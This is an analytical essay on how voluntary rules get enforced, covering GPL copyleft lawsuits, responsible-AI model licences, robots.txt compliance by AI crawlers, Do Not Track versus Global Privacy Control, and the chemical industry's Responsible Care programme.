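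Suppose a company takes a free program that manages network traffic, changes it to extend Wi-Fi range, and ships it in its routers. Under a permissive licence, such as the MIT License, the company must pass on the copyright notice and the licence text, but it can keep its Wi-Fi changes secret. A copyleft licence also requires anyone who distributes a modified program to share its source code on the same terms. The best-known is the GNU General Public License (GPL), whose second version covers Linux, the operating system in many routers. The company can enclose the source code with the product or make a written offer, valid for at least three years, to supply it to anyone, according to the licence text quoted in Orange County Superior Court's *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc* (2025). A rival can then copy the Wi-Fi improvement, but must share its own changes if it ships them.

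The GPL requires people to share source code only if they distribute the program. A hospital that modifies a GPL program and runs it on its own servers does not have to share the modified code.

### Private letters, then lawsuits

WatersTechnology's *Court case probes open-source licences as movement stands at crossroads* recounts that Richard Stallman was writing the first GPL in February 1989, four years after he founded the Free Software Foundation (FSF). The FSF asked contributors to many of its programs to sign over their copyright, so that a single owner could act against violators. Its lawyer Eben Moglen wrote in 2001 that he had enforced the GPL dozens of times in nearly ten years without going to court. He approached companies privately and asked them to publish the code rather than pay damages. They had good reason to agree, because a violator of version 2 of the GPL loses its right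 to distribute the program. A router maker that refused could not lawfully ship another router with the program until the copyright owner restored that right.

In 2003 programmers noticed that a popular Linksys router ran Linux and that Linksys had not published the source code. Linksys released code under pressure, and volunteers used it to start OpenWrt, a replacement system that lets owners add features such as ad-blocking to their routers. But the Free Software Foundation (FSF) still considered the company's compliance incomplete five years later, and in December 2008 it sued Cisco, which had bought Linksys. The two settled in May 2009. Cisco appointed someone to oversee compliance at Linksys and made a donation to the FSF.

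In Germany, Harald Welte, who had written part of the Linux firewall, went to court sooner. In 2004 a Munich court barred Sitecom, a maker of network equipment, from distributing a router containing his code unless it followed the GPL. The court observed that if the GPL were invalid, Sitecom would have no right to distribute the code. Two years later a Frankfurt court ordered D-Link to repay what Welte had spent on buying one of its devices, examining the software and hiring lawyers. By then his volunteer project had closed about 100 cases, mostly without a judgment.

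It was less clear that American courts would treat a broken condition as infringement. Robert Jacobsen ran a volunteer project that wrote software to control model trains. The software's licence allowed copying "provided that" the copier met certain terms, such as describing any changes. Matthew Katzer's company put some of the project's files into a commercial product without the authors' names or the copyright notices. The trial court thought Jacobsen had at most a claim for breach of contract. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that "provided that" made the terms conditions of the permission, so copying that ignored them could infringe copyright. The court also accepted that authors who charge nothing can have an economic interest in such terms, because credit brings a project users and contributors.

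The difference matters because damages for breach of contract usually depend on financial loss, which is hard to show for a program that costs nothing. In an invented example, publishing the router's source code costs the manufacturer 30,000 and earns 5,000 in goodwill, a net cost of 25,000. If the worst outcome is damages of 1,000, the manufacturer is better off keeping the code secret even if it is certain to be punished. If a court might instead issue an injunction that stops router sales for three months, at a cost of 600,000, a 10% chance of that is an expected loss of 60,000, and the company publishes. Injunctions are not automatic. When the case returned to the trial court, Jacobsen failed to get one at first, and in 2010 Katzer settled and agreed to pay $100,000.

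The same legal power worried the programmers who held it. Patrick McHardy, another developer of the Linux firewall, demanded money from a string of companies in Germany over GPL violations. His fellow developers suspended him from the project in 2016. The following year, many Linux developers published a statement promising that first-time violators could keep their rights if they fixed the problem within 30 days of notice. The community's norm restrained the use of copyright law, because companies that feared extortion might have stopped using Linux.

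### A television buyer goes to court

The latest big dispute is over whether customers can enforce the GPL too. Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC), a US nonprofit that supports open-source projects, learned of possible violations in Vizio's televisions from reports to its compliance mailbox, according to its talk *The story of the Vizio lawsuit*. It began contacting Vizio in August 2018 and apparently tried to settle out of court, as the law firm Proskauer notes. This was still normal practice, and National Law Review reported in 2021 that advocacy groups often resolve such disputes that way. Vizio tried and failed six times to supply the code, according to PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial that could shake the smart TV ad*, and SFC sued in October 2021.

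SFC sued Vizio for breach of contract as the buyer of a television. It mainly argues that the GPL is partly a promise made for the benefit of people who receive the software, so they can demand the code themselves. Sonar's *Will the new judicial ruling in the Vizio lawsuit strengthen the GPL* compares this to ordering a cake for one's mother, who could sue the baker if it never arrived. To make this argument, SFC's lawyers had to reject the movement's earlier advice. Mitchell (2023), in *We Were Wrong About the GPLs*, quotes them telling the court that guidance from SFC and the FSF had been legally wrong.

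The court has so far given each side something:

- In December 2023 it held that federal copyright law did not displace the contract claim and let the case continue, according to DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024).
- In December 2025 it ruled that Vizio must let others obtain and modify the source code, but need not let them reinstall a modified version on a television that keeps working properly. SFC replied in *Judge in Vizio Case Rules on Issue Irrelevant to Rights Under Copyleft* (2025) that it had never claimed otherwise.
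- On 17 February 2026, in its latest ruling, it left a jury to decide whether a buyer can enforce the GPL and whether Vizio separately promised the code through an on-screen offer. Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* explains that both questions turn on disputed facts.

The court had scheduled the trial for August 2026, but Software Freedom Conservancy's case page lists the case as ongoing, with a trial date of "late 2026".

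If SFC wins, millions of customers, as well as a few thousand programmers, might be able to enforce the GPL against a television maker. That would raise p, the chance of a penalty, although few customers would go to court over source code. Baker Botts expects SFC to have trouble proving financial harm, but the court could instead order Vizio to hand over the code.

### What compliance costs, and how much of it there is

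Standard tools have made compliance much easier. Most projects use one of a handful of licence texts, so a company's lawyer can study the MIT License once instead of reading a new contract for each program. The SPDX standard gives each common licence a short label, such as "GPL-2.0-only", which a programmer can put at the top of a file. Scanning tools search for these labels and for licence texts. ScanCode, for example, compares files with an index of more than 32,000 texts and variants. A router maker can scan its software before each release and get a list of the notices and source code it must provide.

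These tools lower c in the compliance condition and raise v when outsiders can scan the same files. They work less well on a finished device, which contains the program in compiled form. Investigators like Welte had to buy the device, extract the software and look for traces of code they recognised.

Many software and AI projects lack complete licence documentation. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Riehle and colleagues that 34% of code repositories on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, had no licence file. Wu and colleagues found incomplete licences in between 7% and 15% of the packages in three large software collections. Jewitt and colleagues also audited permissively licensed AI projects for the full licence text and a copyright notice, and found both in 74.2% of 16,408 applications on GitHub but only 3.2%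 of 4,077 models on Hugging Face.

The audit's method explains part of the gap. It took a model's licence from the label its uploader chose, but an application's licence from its files. A model could therefore enter the sample with a label and no licence text, while an application needed some trace of a licence in its files. Still, a difference of 71 percentage points is too large to dismiss. Hugging Face lets uploaders pick a licence from a list without adding its text, and nearly all of them seem to do so.

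An author who leaves the licence text out of her own project also breaks no licence, though she leaves others unsure what they may do with the code. None of these studies shows how many device makers publish the source code they owe, so the evidence for copyleft's success where its enforcers cared most is limited to individual cases.

### Programmers' rules, the state's courts

This success was only partly bottom-up. Programmers chose the rule, persuaded others to adopt it and did most of the policing, often unpaid. But a polite letter from Moglen carried weight because of copyright, which legislatures created and judges enforce. In terms of the compliance condition, the programmers raised p·s without a new statute. The norm and the law complemented each other, since copyright alone would have stopped the router maker from using the program, while Linksys and Sitecom might not have released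 the code if the programmers had relied only on the norm.

Some of the habits survive without a legal threat. Nobody sues an author for leaving out her own licence text, yet about two thirds of repositories in the study by Riehle and colleagues had a licence file. GitHub offers programmers a licence when they start a project, so convenience may explain some of this. Projects also set rules that copyright does little to support, such as rules on AI-written contributions, and enforce them by refusing code that breaks them.

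The arrangement works on companies with something to lose. A firm with a brand and a warehouse full of routers can't ignore an injunction, but an anonymous seller that changes its name every few months probably can. The rule is also easy to follow, since a company can comply by publishing files it already has. A licence that set rules for how a hospital used a program on its wards would be much more demanding, and AI developers have tried licences close to that.

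### Licences that restrict what a model may do

Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) allow people to use and share a model but forbid certain uses. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed them as a way to create and enforce norms alongside legislation. The licence for BLOOM, a language model released in 2022 by the international research project BigScience, forbids using the model "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others" or to give medical advice. It also requires anyone who publishes the model's output to disclose that it is machine-generated. These terms apply directly to deployers, and disclosure is one of the five practices.

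Following copyleft, RAIL licences require anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version, to impose the same restrictions on the next recipient. Companies have written similar licences of their own. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) describes Meta's Llama licence as commercially permissive, with an acceptable use policy and a requirement to credit Meta.

*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) found that some 40,000 software and model repositories had use-restricted licences by the end of 2023. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. Use-restricted licences accounted for 12.1% and ordinary open-source ones for 61.5%. Another count from about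 the same time put AI-specific licences at 19% of licensed models, so the share depends on which licences one includes.

The 2025 study also followed a website where people made 308 licences in 14 months by adding their choice of 15 optional clauses to 10 compulsory ones. Disinformation was among the uses they restricted most, and warfare among those they restricted least, probably because few could imagine their model being used in a war. McDuff and colleagues interpret the similar wording of the main licences as a sign of community consensus. Some of that similarity must come from copying, since lawyers rarely draft from nothing, but the MIT License also became standard through copying.

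### How the terms get lost

A restriction can influence a hospital only if it passes from the model to the software firm that builds the triage tool. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences from models to the software that uses them. They collected the licence details of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models, then searched GitHub for Python programs that named any of 9,112 popular models. To exclude programs that only mentioned a model in a comment, they checked for working code that loaded or ran it. This left 136,375 repositories, and they compared each model's declared licence with the repository's.

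| Model's licence | Share of linked repositories with the same kind |
|---|---|
| Permissive | 91.9% |
| Copyleft | 25.3% |
| Non-commercial | 6.7% |
| Share-alike (a weaker copyleft) | 1.7% |
| AI-specific, usually with use restrictions | 0.4% |

By their rules, the two licences conflicted in 128,568 of 362,424 links, or 35.5%. In 109,214 of these conflicts, a repository under a permissive licence used a model under an AI-specific one. The remaining conflicts made up about 5% of all links. The European Union's licence-comparison tool, which has no rules for AI-specific licences, found conflicts in only 3.2% of the same links.

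The 35.5% is not a rate of proven violations. A repository's licence covers the application's own code, and a developer can release that code under the MIT License while passing on the model's terms in a separate file. Many programs also contain no copy of the model, only its name, and the user's computer downloads it from Hugging Face, which displays its licence. Jewitt and colleagues also did not examine what anybody used the models for, so an application whose licence dropped the ban on harassment might never have been used to harass anyone.

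Still, the 2026 audit supports the same conclusion. It looked for the original notices themselves and found that only 5.75% of applications preserved them, even when the model supplied a complete set. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports similar losses when developers adapt one model into another. Google's Gemma licence restricted how models could be used, but developers who modified a Gemma-licensed model and changed its licence most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such restrictions. The study concludes that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement.

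That fear may be slight because enforcement has been so rare. The legal scholars Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson wrote in 2024 that developers had suspended some accounts but that none had sought damages or an injunction under their terms. In May 2025 McDuff and colleagues still described responsible-use clauses as untested in court. Microsoft did sue a group in December 2024 for using stolen credentials to make harmful images with AI models hosted by Microsoft, but it relied mainly on anti-hacking and similar laws, not on a model licence.

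### Why these licences are harder to enforce

The first difficulty is detecting breaches. Welte could buy a router and find his code inside, but a developer has nothing to inspect when someone downloads a model and uses it to write threats. McDuff and colleagues point out that scanning tools can show that a program includes a model but not how it is used. They hope that hidden marks in a model or its output will eventually help to trace misuse. Such marks would identify the model used to write a threatening letter, but usually not the person who sent it.

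The law is less helpful too. The threat behind the GPL depends on copyright, which may not cover a model, because a model consists largely of numbers that an automated process produced. Lemley and Henderson think it mostly does not. If they are right, someone who copies a model without permission does not infringe copyright, and the developer has to rely on contract, which binds only those who agreed to it. If the software firm drops the terms when it sells its triage tool, the hospital that buys the tool has not agreed to them and may have no legal obligation to follow them.

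Even if copyright does protect a model, the developer might not be able to use it to enforce a ban on harassment. In 2010 a US appeals court considered the licence for the online game *World of Warcraft*, which banned software that plays the game automatically. The court held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term is connected to the rights that copyright protects, such as the right to copy. Jacobsen's terms governed how people copied and changed his files, whereas a ban on harassment governs what people do with a copy they already have.

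It is also unclear who would sue. A company that gives its model away usually wants as many people as possible to build on it, and a lawsuit would drive some of them to other models. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, put use restrictions on its V3 model but released the later R1 under the MIT License. Many of the volunteers who enforce copyleft licences would refuse to help, because the freedom to run a program for any purpose is one of their founding principles. Victims have the strongest motive to sue, but they are not parties to the licence. A win for SFC against Vizio might encourage a victim of harassment to argue that the licence's ban on it was a promise made for her benefit, though she would first have to find the harasser.

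Supporters can reply that the clauses do some good without lawsuits. They give an employee grounds to object to a project, and a platform a reason to take a model down. A hospital's legal department may well follow a written restriction even if nobody would enforce it, as it does many others. This defence has some force for large organisations, which read their contracts. It does less to show that the clauses are a norm in Bicchieri's sense, because a developer who looks at other projects will find that most lack the restrictions.

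The defence also requires the deployer to see the clause. Better tools could help with this with little effort. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype that suggests compatible licences, and it found at least one for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications. Hugging Face could carry the original terms over whenever somebody uploads a modified model, much as hosting companies turned on encryption for their customers. The hospital would then at least know that the model behind its triage tool came with a ban on medical advice.

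## Robots.txt and Do Not Track: requests that sites and crawlers could ignore

A programmer who releases code under the GPL can sue a company that breaks her terms. Robots.txt and Do Not Track had no such law behind them. Website owners use robots.txt, a file on the website, to ask crawlers (programs that fetch pages automatically) to stay out. Do Not Track was a browser setting that let users ask websites not to follow them around the web. Search engines mostly honoured robots.txt for decades, but very few websites ever honoured Do Not Track. California later required many businesses to obey a signal similar to Do Not Track, so we can compare a voluntary request with a legally binding one.

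### What the signals look like

A newspaper that wants crawlers to leave its archive alone puts this line in its robots.txt file, under a line that names the crawlers it means:

`Disallow: /archive/`

A cooperative crawler downloads the file first and skips those pages. The newspaper's server will still send the archive to any crawler that requests it. With Do Not Track switched on, a browser adds this line to each request for a page:

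`DNT: 1`

A website can read a Do Not Track request and track the visitor anyway. Fielding and Singer (2019) acknowledge in the final text of the specification, *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*, that expressing a preference doesn't mean every recipient will comply.

### Why search engines kept to the file

Martijn Koster, a software engineer, proposed robots.txt in 1994, when badly written crawlers were overloading web servers. Few enough people ran crawlers that they could agree on the proposal over a mailing list. Later, a handful of search companies did most of the crawling, and they had good reasons to comply. They lost little by skipping pages that owners didn't want found. Their crawlers also identified themselves by name, and servers logged every request, so an owner could easily see who had ignored the file.

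Site owners also got visitors in return for letting search engines crawl their sites. Lee and Becker say this deal held for 30 years in *Your site, your rules*, a July 2026 announcement by Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for more than 20% of web domains. A search engine that ignored the newspaper's request about its archive risked losing access to the whole paper, including the pages its users wanted most. In the compliance condition, c was low while v and r were high.

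Not every crawler fully complied with robots.txt. In 2017 the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that preserves old web pages, said that robots.txt files written for search engines worked poorly for archives and that it would rely on them less.

### How AI crawlers changed the bargain

A developer that collects text to train a model has no need to send visitors to the sites it crawls. In mid-2025, according to Cloudflare figures summarised in Daniliants' *Cloudflare's managed robots.txt and ad-aware AI bot blocking*, Google crawled about 14 pages for each visitor it referred, OpenAI 1,700 and Anthropic 73,000. These ratios miss some visits from apps, which don't always report where a visitor came from, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of a hundredfold or more between Google and the other two.

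Search itself now sends sites fewer visitors. *terms.txt* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center study of 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result in 15% of searches without an AI summary and 8% of searches with one. They clicked a source cited in the summary in only 1%. Pew didn't claim that the summaries caused the difference, and questions that trigger a summary may have short answers anyway.

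Crawler owners also had more to lose by complying once AI developers wanted the archive as training data, whereas for a search engine it was just one more thing to list. Blocking, the old sanction, works badly too. If the newspaper disallows its entire site and then blocks a crawler that comes anyway, the developer loses only what it would have lost by complying, so the threat of a block gives it no reason to comply.

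Site owners responded by restricting AI crawlers in their robots.txt files. Richard Fletcher of the Reuters Institute found that nearly half of the most-used news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, audited the websites behind three widely used collections of training text. It found that between April 2023 and April 2024, restrictions on AI crawlers rose from almost nothing to cover more than 5% of the text in those collections, and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) summarises another study, which found that the growth in restrictions slowed after this first surge.

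By 2026, 12.7% of leading sites disallowed AI crawlers by name, and another 27.2% disallowed all bots, according to Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026). Only 1.8% explicitly welcomed AI crawlers. Zyte sells scraping tools, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate how many sites object to scraping.

### Which programs comply

AI companies run several kinds of program, and their policies on robots.txt differ by kind:

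| Program | Purpose | Stated policy on robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| Training crawler | Collects pages to train models | OpenAI and Anthropic say theirs follow it |
| Search crawler | Indexes pages so that an assistant can find them later | OpenAI and Anthropic say theirs follow it |
| Page fetcher | Opens a page because a user has just asked something | Anthropic says its fetcher follows the file; Perplexity and Google say theirs generally ignore it; OpenAI says the rules "may not apply" |

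OpenAI reasons that the user, not the company, initiates the fetch. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that until December 2025, the company's documentation listed the fetcher, ChatGPT-User, among the programs that robots.txt governed. OpenAI's argument has some merit, since a person who opens the same page in a browser doesn't consult robots.txt either. But that person would see the newspaper's adverts and might read a second article, while someone who gets the answer from ChatGPT may never visit. Companies that deploy their own browsing agents must also decide whether to follow robots.txt, and following it is one way to limit what an agent may do.

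Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers Selectively Respect Robots.txt Directives*, used web logs from their own institution to test whether bots follow robots.txt in practice. Over 40 days, they posted a series of robots.txt files, from lenient to strict, and tracked how 130 bots that identified themselves responded. The bots were less likely to comply as the rules became stricter, which the compliance condition predicts because stricter rules are more burdensome to obey. Some kinds of bots, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file at all. The study covers only one institution's sites, and bots may treat a university differently from a newspaper that has threatened to sue.

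TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots for access, has broader but less neutral data. Its *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 3.3% of AI bot requests went against robots.txt in the last quarter of 2024 and 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. Digiday's *AI licensing deals, protection measures aren't slowing web scraping* reports that the share reached 30% in the last quarter of 2025, and 42% for ChatGPT-User.

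That ninefold rise in a year could have happened without bots becoming less compliant with robots.txt. Suppose a fetcher never reads the file and 10% of its requests go to sites that disallow it, so its bypass rate is 10%. If more sites add the rule and their share of its requests grows to 30%, its bypass rate rises to 30% even though its behavior hasn't changed. Sites were adding such rules in this period, and traffic was shifting from training crawlers to the fetchers that openly disregard the file. TollBit also counts every request to a disallowed page as a bypass, whatever the operator's stated policy.

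In the first half of 2026, about 15% of the page fetchers TollBit identified reached disallowed pages on European sites, according to PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026). This figure uses a different unit from the earlier 30%, so we can't read it as a fall. ChatGPT-User opened forbidden pages on almost half of the European sites whose files named it, and the figures for Bytespider and Youbot were similar. A fetcher that few sites name will appear compliant by this measure because it has few rules to break. Only 9% of European sites disallow Anthropic's fetcher, for example.

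These counts are all incomplete because a bot posing as an ordinary browser isn't recorded under its own name. The search companies' crawlers were easy to catch because they identified themselves, and an operator that wants to ignore robots.txt now has a reason not to identify its crawler.

### What the courts have made of it

Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET and Mashable, tried to make robots.txt legally enforceable by suing OpenAI under the section of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) that forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted work. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed that claim on 15 December 2025. He compared the file to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass", as quoted in MLex's *US judge rules for OpenAI, says robots.txt files don't control access* (2025).

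Ziff Davis also appealed to the norm, arguing that every reputable company sets its crawlers to obey robots.txt by default, and that OpenAI had reconfigured its own to bypass the file after employees found that compliance hindered their work. Three days after the first ruling, Stein (2025), in *Opinion & Order*, assumed these claims were true for the purposes of the motion but still rejected the argument. The file has an effect only if the bot's creator chooses to heed it, and it remained a request even if reputable operators did so. Common practice can help set the standard of care in a negligence case, but it did not matter under this statute.

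The ruling comes from one trial court and concerns only one section of one law. Ziff Davis can still argue that OpenAI infringed its copyright by copying the articles, and Stein let some of its other claims continue. European law gives such signals more weight. A 2019 EU directive lets copyright owners use a machine-readable signal to exclude their work from commercial data mining, and robots.txt is an obvious candidate for that signal.

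Two American cases from 2026 suggest that a technical barrier is easier to enforce in court than a request, if the right party sues. Both involved SerpApi, which scrapes Google's search results and sells them, and SearchGuard, the system Google uses to keep bots out. In July a California court dismissed Google's DMCA claims but left it free to refile. Another court was more receptive to Reddit, whose posts appear in those results. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains that Reddit had described its licensing agreement with Google in detail, so the court could accept at this early stage that Reddit had authorised Google to guard the posts. In its own case, Google had only asserted that it held licences.

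### From asking to blocking and charging

Website owners can act against crawlers without waiting for the courts. Since December 2024 Cloudflare has offered an easy way to block crawlers that disregard robots.txt, and in July 2025 it opened a marketplace where sites could charge per crawl. *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company announced a switch to paying publishers when their content shapes an AI answer. Cloudflare is becoming a gatekeeper, much as browser makers were for encryption. A bot that abuses its access can lose "Verified" status across all the sites Cloudflare serves, which restores the repeated dealings that once led search engines to respect sites' requests.

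Cloudflare's power to block crawlers is limited because Google, Apple and Microsoft each use one crawler for both search and AI training. In July it said that from 15 September it would block these crawlers from sites that had chosen to block training, which would have removed those sites from search results. It has since dropped that plan, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*. A new setting blocks the crawlers that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon use only for training. It lets in the Google, Apple and Microsoft crawlers, with a robots.txt request not to train on what they collect. Google and Apple honour that request, and Microsoft aims to do so from early 2027. About 17% of Cloudflare's sites refuse AI training, but fewer than 1% refuse search. The system therefore still depends on a request to the companies whose crawlers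 site owners most need to let in, and outsiders cannot easily check what Google does with a page once it has collected it.

Refusing access to AI crawlers can also hurt a site. According to PPC Land's summary of their study, researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers who disallowed AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. Publishers chose when to block, so other changes at the same time might explain part of the drop. Licensing deals have not brought readers back either. TollBit reports that the share of people who clicked through from an AI tool to sites with such deals fell from 8.8% to 1.33% during 2025.

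Better technical blocks on crawlers also have a downside for the public. Tori Noble points out in a June 2026 Techdirt essay that journalists, security researchers and archivists rely on crawling too. Under a loose norm, an archive could explain why its case was different, as the Internet Archive did. A network-wide block by Cloudflare leaves less room for such exceptions unless the company decides to make them.

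### Do Not Track

Do Not Track never had a period of success. Christopher Soghoian and Sid Stamm built a prototype for Firefox in 2009, and in December 2010 staff at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, backed the idea. Firefox, Internet Explorer and Safari supported the signal by April 2011, and Chrome by November 2012. In September 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes web standards, set up a group to agree on what the signal meant. The Digital Advertising Alliance, which represents the main US advertising trade groups, promised at a White House event in February 2012 to honour it.

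The group couldn't agree on what counted as tracking. Privacy advocates wanted companies to stop collecting data about people who sent the signal. Advertisers were more willing to stop showing those people targeted adverts, but wanted to keep collecting data for purposes such as measuring audiences and detecting fraud. Fielding and Singer's final text defines tracking as collecting data about a user's activity "across multiple distinct contexts", and keeping, using or sharing it outside the context it came from. A context is a set of sites under common control, so a large company could still record everything a person did on its own sites. The text doesn't specify what a site must do to comply, which a separate document was meant to cover.

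The second dispute was over defaults. In mid-2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the Do Not Track signal unless users turned it off. Advertisers replied that they had agreed to respect choices made by users, and that this default was Microsoft's choice. Fielding, an editor of the specification, wrote a patch that made Apache, the most popular web server software, ignore the signal from that browser. The final specification reflects their position and requires a general-purpose browser to send no signal until the user makes a deliberate choice.

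The default mattered so much because it affected how much income a site would lose by honouring Do Not Track. Suppose a news site earns twice as much from a visitor it can track as from one it can't. If 5% of visitors send the signal, honouring it costs the site 2.5% of its advertising income. If half send it because of a default, the cost is 25%. A company might accept the smaller loss for the sake of its reputation, but few would accept the larger one. Yet with the setting off by default, most people would never find it, and the signal would protect only a small minority.

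Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort* reports that the Digital Advertising Alliance and the group's co-chair, Peter Swire, had left by September 2013. A few companies, including Twitter and Pinterest, had promised to honour the signal, but without a standard each decided for itself which tracking to stop, according to *The End of Do Not Track*. Twitter stopped honouring the signal in 2017. A 2013 California law required sites to disclose how they responded to the signal but not to honour it, and many sites wrote in their privacy policies that they didn't respond.

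By 2018 all the major browsers could send the Do Not Track signal, as W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018) notes. W3C closed its Do Not Track group on 17 January 2019 because, as Jia (2019) told members, "adoption has not proceeded". Apple removed the setting from Safari a month later. The University of Oxford's *Do Not Track* (2020) explains that an unusual setting can help trackers recognise a browser, so turning on Do Not Track may have made people slightly easier to track.

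Every term of the compliance condition favoured ignoring Do Not Track. Honouring the signal cost money, and users couldn't see whether a site had honoured it, because the records were on other companies' servers. Most users had never heard of the firms that tracked them, so those firms had little reputation to lose. Browser makers could quickly check a site's encryption, but they couldn't check whether it honoured the signal. A patient who asks a hospital not to let a program rank her is in much the same position as those users.

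### The same request with a law behind it

In 2020 Ashkan Soltani, Sebastian Zimmeck and a group of publishers, browser makers and privacy organisations proposed Global Privacy Control. It works almost identically. The browser adds this line to each request:

`Sec-GPC: 1`

Privacy law in some American states, however, treats the line as a legal instruction from the user not to sell her data. *The Need for a (Research) Sandstorm through the Privacy Sandbox* (2025) lists California, Colorado, Connecticut and New Jersey as states that required businesses to respect it as of November 2025. California's law also covers sharing data for targeted advertising across sites. It applies to companies with annual revenue above roughly $26 million, and to smaller ones that trade in the data of at least 100,000 Californians or earn half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data.

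California has fined companies that ignored it:

- In August 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million, partly because its site took no notice of the signal.
- In July 2025 the health publisher Healthline paid $1.55 million after investigators found that it went on sharing data with advertisers when they had opted out, including through the signal.
- In September 2025 the retailer Tractor Supply paid $1.35 million over several failings, one of which was that it did not honour such signals.

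That September, regulators in California, Colorado and Connecticut also began a joint search for businesses that disregarded the signal. Much as Chrome tests for encryption, they can at least partly test for this by visiting a site with the signal on and seeing what its pages send to advertisers.

Hausladen and colleagues (2025) used a similar method in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, running a crawler over 11,708 sites several times between December 2023 and April 2024. Many sites store a visitor's choices in a short "privacy string" that advertising companies can read. The crawler compared these strings before and after it sent the signal. Of the sites that had such strings and appeared to be covered by California's law, fewer than half changed all of them to show that the visitor had opted out. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) warns that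 the strings reflect a site's real behaviour imperfectly, and that some sites subject to the law may not use them at all.

After more than a year of enforcement, perhaps half of the sites honoured the newer signal, whereas almost none had honoured Do Not Track. The law may not explain the whole difference. The measurements are years apart, and by 2024 many sites had bought consent software that could respond to the signal automatically, which made compliance easier. The measurements also cover different sites, and those that maintain privacy strings have already made some effort to comply. Honouring the newer signal also requires less of a site, which can still collect data for its own use, whereas many advocates of Do Not Track wanted collection to stop.

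A better test would visit the same sites at the same time from states with and without such a law. *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time* (2024) used this design to study a related requirement, that sites offer visitors a way to opt out. It checked 1,016 popular sites twice a month from January to July 2023, from California, Colorado and Virginia, and from Illinois, which had no comparable law. Some sites offered an opt-out link in all four states, which suggests that a state law can change practice beyond its borders. But a significant number of sites subject to California's law offered no way to opt out even to Californians.

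In October 2025 California also passed a law for browsers, the Opt Me Out Act, which requires every browser maker to include a setting for the signal that is easy to find and use from 1 January 2027. When the Act passed, Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo had a built-in setting, but Chrome, Safari and Edge users had to install an extension. The Act doesn't require makers to turn the setting on, so the old argument over defaults may matter less this time. Businesses have to honour the signal however many people send it, and a regulator can check whether they do by turning it on herself.

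## Chemical and nuclear industry self-regulation: with and without inspection

A regulator can test a website's response to Global Privacy Control remotely, but checking whether a chemical plant handles its waste carefully, or whether a reactor's night shift is awake, usually requires a visit from someone who knows the work. Both the American chemical and nuclear industries wrote safety rules for their own members after disasters. The chemical makers at first let each company assess its own compliance, while the reactor owners sent inspectors.

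### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the whole chemical industry's reputation suffered. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. According to industry polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another, so a careful company could do little on its own to save its reputation.

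In 1989 the chemical industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, from emergency planning to overseeing how customers handled chemicals. The codes required these practices without setting specific targets for results. For instance, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but it decided by how much. King and Lenox point out that it could comply by phasing out a solvent or by using less paper in its offices.

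Each member assessed its own progress every year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check it. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could in principle revoke a membership, but it had expelled nobody when King and Lenox wrote, and antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another.

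Peer pressure among chemical companies was weak at first. Nash (2002) explains in *Industry Codes of Practice* that only a hired consultant saw individual companies' results, so peers could not use them to shame companies that lagged. In 1996 the association set a deadline of the end of 1999 for full adoption and began to tell a board committee which companies were behind. In 2000 it decided to rank all 191 members on parts of the codes and send them the ranking. Some companies reportedly resigned under the pressure.

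### Adverse selection and moral hazard

A scheme suffers from adverse selection when it attracts the least desirable members because its organizers can't tell them from the others. It suffers from moral hazard when its protection leads members to take less care. A dirty chemical company might join Responsible Care to hide among cleaner ones and then spend less on pollution control because membership keeps critics away. After an accident, it could also cite its membership as evidence that it had followed accepted practice.

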